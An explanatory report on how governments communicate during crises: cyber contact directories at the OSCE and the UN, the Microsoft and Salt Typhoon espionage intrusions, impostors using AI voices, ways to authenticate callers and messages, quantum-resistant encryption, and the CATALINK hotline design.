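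The contacts meet once a year. In June 2024, 86 contacts from 51 states met in Vienna, according to the OSCE. A separate working group meets four times a year. Governments can volunteer to champion a measure, and so far 26 states have done so, covering nine of the 16 measures.

OSCE staff also run communication checks, in which they send the contacts a test message and see who replies. The published accounts of the meetings give attendance but no response rates, and attendance is a poor guide to whether a ministry would answer on a Sunday night. The network did not prevent hackers from disabling Viasat's modems in 2022, although it had existed for years and both Russia and Ukraine were participants.

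### The UN directory

A much larger, global directory lists national contacts for cyber crises. Experts at the United Nations first suggested such contacts in 2013, and a working group of all member states agreed in 2022 to create the directory. Under the chair's draft in UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair* (2023), the directory was meant to ease communication in urgent or significant incidents and prevent misunderstandings. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states (Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024)). About 120 states had joined by autumn 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, and 125 by July 2026, just under two thirds of the UN's members.

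The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs the directory, which is a list on a protected website. States that join can look each other up and contact each other directly. They are asked to provide a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Germany, for example, lists its foreign office and its national cybersecurity agency. If another state finds an attack coming through German servers, its foreign ministry can ask the German foreign office for a political explanation while its technicians send the server addresses to the agency.

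States have not agreed on a format for messages. UN staff circulated an example in March 2025, but Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the template among the open questions. States described what they wanted from the template in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Thailand asked for fields showing how urgent and how confidential a message is. Russia thought the example could serve diplomats but said technicians need precise data about an attack. Côte d'Ivoire warned against any procedure that would slow people down in an emergency.

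For now, senders write whatever they think useful, and two governments may not mean the same thing by a "serious" incident. Several states proposed a common glossary, but others objected that it would take too long and fail. According to the Dominican Republic, members of the Organization of American States have agreed on something narrower, a common scale for the severity of incidents, which helps them judge how much help a neighbour needs.

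UN staff test the directory with a "ping", an email asking each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. They sent the first in June 2024. Regular tests matter because people change jobs and lists go out of date, a problem UNIDIR (2023) raised before the directory opened. But 24 hours is a long time in a cyberattack. Estonia's largest bank was back online within two hours of each attack in May 2007. A reply also shows only that somebody reads the inbox, and that person may lack the authority to act on a real warning.

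In March 2025 the UN held the first simulation exercise for the contacts, with help from UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. Exercises can reveal problems that a ping doesn't, such as a technical contact who needs three signatures before replying.

The working group ended in July 2025 and called for regular pings and exercises in its final report. A permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, took over the directory and held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. Its thematic groups will meet on 7–11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). The groups can make recommendations, but states still decide by consensus, so a single government can block a template. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that the new body has inherited the old divisions between states.

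Those divisions were plain at the July session. Russia, which takes credit for proposing the directory, complained that some governments ignore its requests for political reasons, and that some have named contacts who lack the authority to help or are not always available. Germany said that a state it did not name kept sending it the same message, even after the German cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and referred the sender to another authority that could deal with the request. Germany called this neither responsible nor sincere.

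These complaints may not concern the same messages, but they show that two governments can exchange messages without agreeing on what counts as an answer. A sender who wants technical evidence may regard a referral to another office as a refusal and ask again, and the recipient may then regard the repeated request as harassment. A template could reduce this confusion by giving each request a number and a deadline, and by letting the recipient mark it as answered, referred or declined.

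Small states have a more practical worry about staffing. Vanuatu told the meeting that the same few officials have to handle the UN directory, a separate network for cybercrime, regional arrangements and the links between technical teams. Australia asked states not to overwhelm national contacts with requests. The European Union sees the directory as a tool for states that have no other contact, and opposes using it to replace relationships that work (*EEAS's EU Statement (2026)*). This makes sense for France and Germany, whose officials know each other well, but two distant countries without embassies in each other's capitals may have only the directory.

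### What to put in a cyber warning

A government that warns another about a missile launch can usually say where the missile came from, but the victim of a cyberattack may know only that the commands came from a rented or hijacked server in another country. The White House faced this problem in October 2016, when officials had traced the probing of election systems to a Russian company's servers but not to the Russian state.

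Asking a rival government whether it caused a cyber incident may not help much, since guilty and innocent governments issue the same denials. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival caused a blackout, a denial leaves that chance at 50%.

A request for action can reveal more. Suppose the victim asks the rival to shut down a server that is directing the attack. An innocent government would do this within a day 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 20% of the time. If the server goes quiet, the chance that the rival is guilty becomes:

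0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2, or 20%

If the server stays up, the chance of guilt rises to 80%. These percentages are invented, and a clever attacker can defeat the test. If the guilty government has plenty of other servers, it might shut one down 70% of the time to look helpful. The chance of guilt would then fall only from 50% to about 47% when the server goes offline, though the victim would still face one fewer hostile server.

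To make such a request, the victim has to say what it has found. It can usually safely share a server address that appears in its own records. It is much riskier to reveal that a spy or a tapped computer has identified the unit behind the attack, because the other side can then look for the leak. Leaving this out protects the source, but the recipient can then easily respond by asking for proof. Russia has repeatedly raised the need for proof at the UN, where it presents the directory as an alternative to "unsubstantiated" accusations.

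The recipient may also be the attacker, in which case it learns from the message that the victim has noticed the intrusion and which tools the victim has found. It can then move to other servers, destroy evidence or speed up the attack. A victim that has found spies in its email may therefore want to remove them before telling anyone abroad. In a blackout, the victim has less to lose by writing because the attacker already knows that the victim has noticed. The victim should still keep quiet about any intruders it is watching elsewhere.

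A channel can avoid these problems by leaving out both blame and intelligence, as Elmgren and Koh propose for AI incidents. The UN directory has moved in the same direction, because some states objected to its use for political judgements of other states' conduct. According to Dominioni, a proposal for an international council to attribute attacks did not win wide support. The government in the blackout still needs to ask who was responsible, but it could do that through a separate political channel and send the server address through the technical contact, so that an argument over blame does not stop the technical work.

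### Do the channels help?

The best argument for contact lists is that most of the governments a victim needs to reach did not launch the attack. Hackers often work through computers in several countries, whose governments may not know about the activity but have good reason to stop it. The victim can share more with these governments than with the attacker, and they have less reason to lie. The main problem is finding the right office quickly, which a directory solves.

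At the UN in July 2026, Tonga described how hackers had attacked its health system in 2025. It already had working relationships with partners abroad, who sent help quickly. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. This supports the case for building contacts in advance, but the relationships came from a decade of regional cooperation, and Tonga did not credit the global directory.

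The Dominican Republic was more sceptical, although it has helped to lead work on confidence-building measures in the Americas. It recalled an attack on public services in its region with ransomware, which criminals use to lock up computers and demand payment. It said that direct technical help from one country to another was what mattered during the crisis. It added that the measures had made that help easier to offer and accept, but were not tools for responding in real time.

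Evidence that the channels work between adversaries is much weaker. Russia refused Estonia's request for legal help in investigating the 2007 attacks. The October 2016 message got a late denial, and the US–China hotline has no publicly known success. Some successes may be unreported, since governments have little reason to announce that they cleared up a misunderstanding. Outside research cannot yet supply the missing evidence. *Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a paper from interface, finds that studies of how states carry out such measures are still limited, especially comparisons between regions.

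Publishing the results of the ping tests would be an easy improvement. The Dominican Republic wants states to share response figures, and Russia wants states to receive the results so that they can deal with "dead contacts". Their reasons differ, but both are right. If a state knows that its counterpart answered last month's test within an hour, it can treat silence during an attack as a possible refusal. Without that record, it cannot tell whether the counterpart is refusing to reply or has stopped checking the inbox.

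## Intruders and impostors on official lines

When hackers wiped the core of Kyivstar's network in December 2023, Ukrainians noticed at once because their phones stopped working. Spies, by contrast, need the network to keep running so they can keep listening, and an official may use a compromised phone or mailbox for months without noticing anything wrong. In one respect this is worse than an outage, because someone whose phone stops working looks for another way to communicate.

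### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including senior American officials. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks for the US government.

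The hackers, known as Storm-0558, could open mailboxes without a password because they had a secret key for signing Microsoft's login tokens. When a user logs in to Microsoft's web email, an identity system checks the password and gives the browser a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, signed with the key. From then on, the mail server checks only the signature, and if it is valid, opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore write a token in any user's name and skip the login.

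The key should have been useless for reading government email. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the procedure led to a major outage. The key also belonged to the system for consumer accounts, and government departments use a different system with its own keys. But Microsoft had begun publishing the valid keys for both systems in one place without properly updating the software meant to tell them apart. The mail server therefore accepted a consumer key's signature on a token for an ambassador's account. According to the Board, the hackers could have opened essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

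The hackers, who were linked to China, chose their victims carefully. These included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's top official for East Asia. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, which he had put off in February because of the balloon. The hackers could read American diplomats' plans for resuming talks at a time when China's defence ministry was declining American calls.

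The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid extra for a log that recorded access to individual emails. Its security staff had written their own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity that set it off in mid-June could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. They confirmed the intrusion on 19 June, while Blinken was in Beijing.

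Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected devices. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones, which turned out to be unrelated to the breach. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens, and it shut the hackers out by the next day. The Commerce Department, which had not paid for the premium log, learned of the theft from Microsoft and could not check for itself what the hackers had already done.

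The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, soon realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and took about six months to correct it. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the key had been stolen. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), by a Board member, credits the company with "significant effort" on security since then.

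The Board reported stolen emails but no forged ones. However, an intruder with full access to an ambassador's mailbox could presumably also have sent emails from it. The recipient would have seen a message from the right address, on the right system, in reply to a real conversation.

### Inside the phone companies

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine major American providers, including AT&T and Verizon, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

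A call record shows the two numbers, the time and length of the call and, for a mobile phone, often a rough location. Anne Neuberger, then a senior cybersecurity official at the White House, said the hackers could "geolocate millions of individuals, to record phone calls at will" (ThePrint). Officials believed the hackers first worked out who owned each phone and then spied on the calls and texts of "government targets of interest" (Fortune (2024)). Many of the people affected were in and around Washington.

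Call records can reveal a good deal in a crisis, even to a spy who can't hear the calls. If the defence secretary, the American commander in the Pacific and the heads of several power companies start phoning each other at three in the morning, the spy can tell that something is being decided and roughly what it concerns.

The surveillance data is valuable because it shows Beijing whom the American government is watching. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap a line with a court order. Beijing can search the records of those orders for its own agents and warn any it finds, while agents who aren't listed can probably carry on.

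The FBI later had a similar problem with one of its own systems. In February 2026 it began investigating a breach that probably exposed the phone numbers of people it was monitoring (Nextgov, *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers*, 2026). It classed the breach as a "major incident" (Bloomberg Government, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'*, 2026). The hackers seem to have got in through the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider (Fox News, 2026, citing Politico).

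According to The Record, Salt Typhoon targeted Donald Trump and officials from both 2024 presidential campaigns, and in some cases intercepted audio and text. Neuberger said in December 2024 that she did not believe the hackers had obtained any classified communications (Fortune (2024)). Even unclassified calls would interest a rival before a negotiation, though, because officials use ordinary phones to arrange meetings, sound each other out and complain about their colleagues.

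In June 2022, two years before the hacks came to light, a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks. The agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be right about the standards, but they might not have stopped the intruders. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old protocol that phone companies use to route calls between their networks. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used it only for some early reconnaissance, not to break in. The hackers got in by more ordinary means, and Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said "the most basic vulnerabilities" still provide the entry points (CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026)).

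### Are the intruders gone?

In early December 2024, about six months into the investigation, American officials admitted that the hackers were still inside the networks (Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024)). By the end of the month, AT&T said it could see "no activity by nation-state actors in our networks", and Verizon said it had contained the incident, according to Total Telecom.

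T-Mobile caught its intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). SC Media also lists Viasat, whose modems Russia disabled in 2022, among the victims of the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. A ministry that switched from its phone company to Viasat's satellites to escape the group might still have been exposed to it.

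Outsiders cannot check what AT&T and Verizon say. Both companies had the security firm Mandiant assess their networks but refused to give the assessments to Senator Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission withdrew the security rules it had adopted after the hacks, although it conceded in its own ruling that vulnerabilities "are still being exploited" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*). The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun investigating Salt Typhoon, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, so there is no public account as thorough as the one on Microsoft.

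Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that American intelligence agencies, too, had given him "conflicting" assessments and that he believed the hackers were still inside (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). In February 2026 Machtinger called the threat "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that the group's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, 2026).

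A government planning for a crisis should assume that the hackers are still in the companies' networks, although the ongoing threat does not prove that they are in any particular one. The companies may well have removed everyone they found, but skilled hackers are hard to detect, and nobody has published evidence that the networks are free of them.

### What an encrypted app leaves exposed

CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (18 December 2024) was the official response to Salt Typhoon. It told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications and named Signal, a free messaging app, as an example. It also told iPhone users to turn off a setting that sends a message as an ordinary text when the encrypted service is unavailable. With that setting on, a network failure could cause a message to be sent unencrypted without the user noticing, and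 intruders in the phone company's network could read it.

This is good advice against someone tapping the network, but it doesn't hide a phone's location or protect a message from anyone the sender has invited to read it.

In March 2025 Michael Waltz, the US national security adviser, set up a Signal group to discuss air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The group included the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defence, and the director of the CIA. Waltz also added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, by mistake. According to the Guardian, Waltz's phone had earlier saved Goldberg's number under the name of a White House spokesman. Goldberg appeared as "JG", and none of the others asked who that was. On 15 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted the launch times of the American aircraft about half an hour before the first one took off.

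The encryption worked throughout, but one of the people receiving the plans was a journalist. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending such information over Signal from his personal phone, and had created a risk to the mission and the pilots. On a dedicated government system, an administrator controls who has an account, so Waltz could not have added a journalist by tapping the wrong contact. But ministers use Signal because it is on their phones and their colleagues already use it.

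Signal can also delete messages automatically, although American law requires officials to keep records of government business. A company called TeleMessage sold a modified version of Signal that looked and worked like the original but sent a copy of each message to an archive. On 30 April 2025, a photographer captured Waltz using it at a cabinet meeting.

Within days a hacker broke into TeleMessage's systems and told the news site 404 Media that it had taken 15 to 20 minutes. Anyone on the internet could open a diagnostic page on an archive server and download a snapshot of the server's memory, which contained passwords and readable messages. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption all the way to the archive, but an analysis of its software showed that the messages were readable on its own server. Reuters found more than 60 government users in the stolen data, including diplomats,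 Secret Service staff and at least one person at the White House. The hacker did not obtain messages from Waltz or other cabinet members, apparently only because he didn't try for long. TeleMessage suspended its services on 5 May.

Governments can keep records without this weakness by encrypting each copy on the official's phone so that only the government's archivists can decrypt it. Someone who stole the archive from the company storing it would then be unable to read it.

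Malicious software on a phone can read messages from any app, however well encrypted, because the phone has to decrypt them to show them to its owner. Hackers often don't need malicious software. In February 2026 German security agencies warned that attackers were posing as Signal's support staff and asking politicians, military officers and journalists for their PINs. An attacker who takes over an account this way can also write to the victim's colleagues, who will see a message from a contact they trust.

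### Impostors

On the night of 15 November 2022, after a missile killed two people in Poland, President Andrzej Duda spent hours on the phone with other leaders as Poland tried to work out whether Russia had attacked a NATO member. One of the callers was a Russian prankster with a French accent who claimed to be Emmanuel Macron. Duda talked to him for about seven minutes, telling him about a conversation with Joe Biden and saying that he did not want a war with Russia. Duda's office said that the president grew suspicious and ended the call, and that it was looking into how the caller had got through.

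The hoax did no known harm. The caller did not need AI, because he called on a busy evening when Duda's staff were expecting calls from presidents. A hostile government could have used the same seven minutes to find out how Poland meant to respond, or to give Duda a false account of what France would do.

AI has made impersonation more convincing and much cheaper. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The man asked pointed questions about the American election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found this out of character and hung up.

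In mid-June 2025 somebody opened a Signal account under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The name looked like the secretary of state's email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July. Officials described the attempts as unsophisticated and unsuccessful, but learned of them only when suspicious recipients asked.

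The case was one of many. In May 2025 senators, governors and business executives had received calls and texts from someone who posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and seemed to have her phone contacts. In July, shortly before trade talks between America and China, American trade groups, law firms and government agencies received an email in the name of John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, asking for their views on draft sanctions. The attachment contained spyware, which investigators traced to a Chinese group. In December 2025 the FBI said that people had been posing as senior American officials since at least 2023. Typically the impostors start with small talk, suggest moving to an encrypted app, and then ask for a login code, a document, money or an introduction to someone more important.

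Officials who have followed CISA's advice expect to hear from colleagues on Signal, which makes an impostor's message there more plausible. The advice was still right, because the phone networks were not safe, but it kept messages confidential and left users to verify who had sent them.

### Checking who is calling

The simplest check is to hang up and **call back** on a number obtained earlier. Duda's staff could have phoned the Élysée Palace. An impostor then has to control the real number as well as imitate the voice. Criminals sometimes take over a number by SIM-swapping, which means persuading the phone company to move it to their own SIM card. CISA advises officials to set a PIN with their phone company to make this harder, though an intruder already inside the company might not need to persuade anyone. Calling back also fails if the number came from the suspicious message itself, or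 if the phones are down.

**Pre-shared codes** let officials check each other's identity on a call without relying on the phone company. Two officials meet while relations are calm, and each takes home the same list of questions and answers. On a call, one reads out a question and the other gives the answer. Both then cross it off, because anyone listening in could use the answer on a later call. An impostor can still defeat the method by phoning both officials at once, relaying the questions and answers between them, and lying once the check is over.

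The one-time tape on the Washington–Moscow hotline hid the text of messages, but someone who controlled the cable could still alter them. The two sides can guard against this by attaching a code calculated from the content of each message. Suppose Washington wants to tell Moscow that 25 aircraft will take part in an exercise, and the two sides share two secret numbers, 37 and 12. Washington multiplies 25 by 37 and adds 12, which gives 937, then divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 28. It sends "25, 28", and Moscow repeats the calculation to check that it also gets 28.

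An attacker who changes 25 to 52 also has to change the 28 to 17, but he can't work out that number without the secret numbers. All 101 possible remainders look equally likely to him, so he has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing right. Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long, which makes a correct guess practically impossible. As with the tape, the two sides need fresh secret numbers for every message.

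**Signed messages** do not require a shared secret. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. This suits a directory with 125 member states, since each state could publish one key instead of exchanging secrets with 124 others. The recipient still has to be sure that the public key is genuine, ideally because a diplomat delivered it in person. If someone steals a signing key, as Storm-0558 did, their forgeries will pass the signature check, and a recipient who relies on the signature alone will trust them more than unsigned messages. Governments may also hesitate to sign something sensitive, because the other side could publish it with proof of who wrote it.

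**Hardware keys**, small devices that plug into a computer or touch a phone, protect the account from which an official writes. CISA considers them the most effective option. The older method is to text the user a code, but anyone inside the phone network can read it, and an attacker can trick the user into typing it on a fake website. A hardware key instead signs a challenge that includes the site's address, so a signature made for a fake site does not work on the real one.

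Hackers try to bypass login checks. In 2021 the hacking group Storm-0558 copied a Microsoft engineer's login token from his compromised computer after he had logged in, then used it to enter the company's network as him. In 2025 hackers posing as a State Department official persuaded Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia, to create special email passwords that bypass the second login check. Hackers also target the makers of security devices. In 2011 hackers whom researchers link to Storm-0558 stole the secrets behind RSA's SecurID devices, which generated login codes for tens of millions of people.

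**Staff who know each other** can notice things that no device can, as Cardin did. They can also ask about something only the real person would remember. In 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed a cloned voice by asking the supposed chief executive which book he had recommended a few days earlier. Both checks work less well against an intruder who has spent six weeks reading the real person's email and knows his jokes, his assistants' names and what he has said recently. They also work badly between Washington and Beijing, because purges and dismissals keep removing officials who know each other.

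Stricter checks make it more likely that a real message gets rejected. General Hugh Shelton, the top American officer under Bill Clinton, wrote that the president's card of nuclear authentication codes once went missing for months. A government that loses its codes in a crisis would fail the same check as an impostor, and an official who wants to avoid a difficult call can claim that he couldn't verify the caller. Two governments should therefore agree in advance what happens when a check fails. The recipient should treat the message as unconfirmed, say so, and try a second method on another channel, such as calling the embassy. Meanwhile, it can avoid doing anything it couldn't undo if the message turned out to be false.

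### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Governments are preparing for quantum computers that could undermine both the encryption and the signatures that most official communications use. One of the 46 hypotheses Microsoft drew up to explain the 2023 theft was that the hackers had a quantum computer that could break its encryption, though nothing suggests that they did.

Signal users who have never met can agree on a secret key over a network that spies are watching. In a toy version, both users know the numbers 5 and 23. Anna secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Boris secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Anna then raises 19 to the power of 6, and Boris raises 8 to the power of 15. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, which is their key. A spy sees 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers to get the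 2. He can find one by trying every possibility when the numbers are this small, but ordinary computers would take far too long with the enormous numbers in real systems. A large quantum computer could quickly work out the secret numbers from the ones sent.

NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. They rely on different mathematical problems, which researchers expect quantum computers to find hard as well. Signal began adding this kind of protection in 2023. Governments have set themselves deadlines:

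| | Early steps | Target for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New equipment for national security systems must comply from January 2027 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, most important systems by 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk systems by the end of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Australia | Plans by the end of 2026, start on critical systems by the end of 2028 | End of 2030 |

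Governments had published these timetables by the end of 2025. They matter even before a large enough quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. A diplomatic message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years needs encryption that can withstand the computers of 2051. Salt Typhoon's access to the phone networks is useful for this kind of collection.

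Signatures are less urgent, because a quantum computer built in 2040 could not forge a message in time to affect a crisis in 2026. The exception is equipment that will stay in service for decades and accepts any software update with a valid signature, such as a satellite terminal.

Both ends of a link between two governments must switch to the same encryption method. This could be awkward for Washington and Beijing, because China is developing its own standards and each side may distrust the other's. They could avoid the choice by using one-time keys, which even a quantum computer cannot break, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963. Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter would take up about 18 kilobytes, so a 64-gigabyte memory card, carried by courier, would hold enough key for about 3.5 million letters of that length.

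## CATALINK and the design of a hotline for damaged networks

Two governments that share unbreakable keys may still be unable to talk if someone cuts the cables and jams the satellites between them. At a Stanford workshop on nuclear command systems in January 2019, Eric Grosse, a former vice-president for security engineering at Google, proposed a hotline for such conditions. His proposal grew into CATALINK, a design for a text hotline that the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states could share. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the project, intends it as a backup to the existing hotlines.

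### Why the existing lines might not be enough

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists hotlines for only eight of them. Russia has lines to the United States, France, Britain and China. The United States also has lines to China and India, and India has lines to Pakistan and China. Israel and North Korea do not appear on the list. The gap is slightly smaller than the list suggests, because American and British leaders talk often without calling any of their lines a hotline.

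Each line also connects only two governments, but a crisis over Kashmir could involve China as well as India and Pakistan. China and Pakistan have no hotline on the list, so India would have to talk to each of them separately, and they would need another way to talk to each other.

War could also destroy the lines. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, who wrote in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals. It also quotes Paul Bracken of Yale, who warned that militaries plan to attack enemy communications without considering how this might escalate the war. Disabling the enemy's command network may also cut off the only people able to order a ceasefire.

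The complaint about ageing equipment is less convincing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* calls older systems inconsistent and says they have not reliably reduced the risk of escalation. But the Washington–Moscow hotline has run on modern computers since 2008, and in most of the known failures between Washington and Beijing, the phone worked but nobody wanted to answer it. The better argument is that nobody has tested any of these lines in a war between nuclear powers.

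### Trying the idea on imaginary crises

Grosse's idea was the starting point for a second Stanford workshop, on 21–22 October 2019, which the MacArthur Foundation paid for. Experts from government, industry and universities worked through four scenarios:

- A clash near Taiwan sinks an American frigate and two Chinese submarines. Both leaders want to negotiate, but neither wants to look weak by calling first.
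- North Korea's army goes to its highest alert without explanation and does not respond to messages.
- A NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian batteries in Kaliningrad. An American AI warning system then reports a growing chance of a counterattack, perhaps because hackers have corrupted its training data.
- Terrorists may have hidden radioactive bombs in several capitals, and the CIA needs to reach their commander.

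The participants decided that text would be enough for most exchanges between leaders. They rejected video because it needs a lot of data and because people from different cultures may misread each other's body language. Pictures seemed more useful, since a leader might want to send a radar track as evidence that an attack was an accident. An ordinary encrypted app seemed good enough for contacting the terrorists, because reaching them quickly mattered more than secrecy. The group therefore chose to design for heads of state first.

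Better equipment would help most in the Kaliningrad case. The main obstacle is pride in the Taiwan case and a lack of response in the Korean case.

In May 2023 the institute brought together policymakers, diplomats and engineers in London, including people from China, Russia, India and Pakistan. They discussed a crisis over Taiwan and another between China, India and Pakistan. Wehsener and Mishra report that all the participants thought CATALINK could be a helpful addition, but they disagreed about who should have it. Some wanted to give it to military commanders. Others wanted to include states without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, because one of these states would probably be involved in any nuclear crisis. Some wanted to start by improving existing lines, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries.

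The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes the most relevant exercise, held in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played four fictional nuclear powers that lost internet and secure military links after damage to undersea cables. As more systems failed, the players could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical faults, so they did not know whether to answer with diplomacy or force. They tried social media and public speeches, but these had their own credibility problems. Intermediaries could vouch for a message but might take too long. CATALINK's own promoters ran the exercise and chose a scenario in which communications fail, but it still illustrates well how a broken cable can look like an attack.

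### The Puck, the Broker and ROCCS

CATALINK has three parts. One, **the Puck**, is a small, sturdy computer that only sends and receives encrypted messages. Its designers compare it to a modern version of the two-way pagers of the 1980s and 1990s. It runs on a 12-volt battery, a generator or an external supply, and connects to an ordinary keyboard and screen. An aide would keep it near the leader at all times, much as an officer with the nuclear codes accompanies the American president.

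**The Broker** connects the Puck to the outside world. It checks which networks are working and picks a route for each message.

**ROCCS**, short for Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communications System, is the network of last resort. It is a mesh network, in which each device, or node, passes on messages for the others. If one node fails, its neighbours send the message another way. Unlike an ordinary mobile network, a mesh has no core whose failure can cut off its users, as happened at Kyivstar. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans, according to the Nautilus Institute. ROCCS would use several radio bands as well as satellites and cables, and it would run all the time.

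### One message from Delhi to Islamabad

Suppose India accidentally fires a missile into Pakistan, as it did in March 2022, but this time the two countries are already fighting and their phone lines are down. India's prime minister wants to tell Pakistan's that the launch was a mistake. The two sides exchanged secret keys in person when they joined CATALINK, so both Pucks hold the same key.

1. **Starting up.** An aide in Delhi switches on the Puck. Each piece of software checks the next one before running it, beginning with a piece that nobody can alter. The user logs in with a password and a hardware key.
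2. **Writing.** The prime minister types a short text in his own language or picks one that the two governments have already agreed and translated, such as "No launch detected".
3. **Encrypting.** When he presses send, the Puck encrypts the text with the shared key. It also attaches an authentication code, or tag, which will show if anyone alters the message.
4. **Choosing a route.** The Broker tries the normal networks first. If none works, it hands the message to ROCCS.
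5. **Relaying.** The message passes from node to node until it reaches Islamabad. The nodes do not have the key, so they cannot read it.
6. **Opening.** An alert tells the Pakistani staff to start their Puck, which checks the tag, decrypts the text and sends a receipt to Delhi.
7. **Replying.** A translator works on the text, and Pakistan's prime minister answers by the same method.

The designers suggest encrypting messages with AES-256, an American standard, but would let each sender choose another cipher of the same type, so that Russia and China need not rely on an American one. Ciphers of this type use a key that both sides already share. A quantum computer would not help much in breaking them, because the best known quantum method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key.

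The designers estimate that starting the Puck and writing, sending and reading a message would take roughly 10 minutes, including a first translation, if the other side is ready. That is not much faster than in June 1967, when Kosygin's threat reached Johnson 17 minutes after it left Moscow. Messages agreed in advance would save much of the time, and both sides would already know what they meant.

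The radio link would also limit what leaders can send. At 75 bits a second, the speed American planners consider enough for nuclear forces under the worst conditions, a 200-character message with its tag takes about 25 seconds to travel from one node to the next, or about four minutes over ten hops. A 50-kilobyte picture of a radar track would take an hour and a half per hop. The pictures the Stanford group wanted would therefore need a faster route, which the leaders might no longer have.

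With a receipt, Delhi knows that someone has opened the message, even if Islamabad doesn't reply. But without one, Delhi can't tell whether the network has failed or Islamabad has left its Puck switched off.

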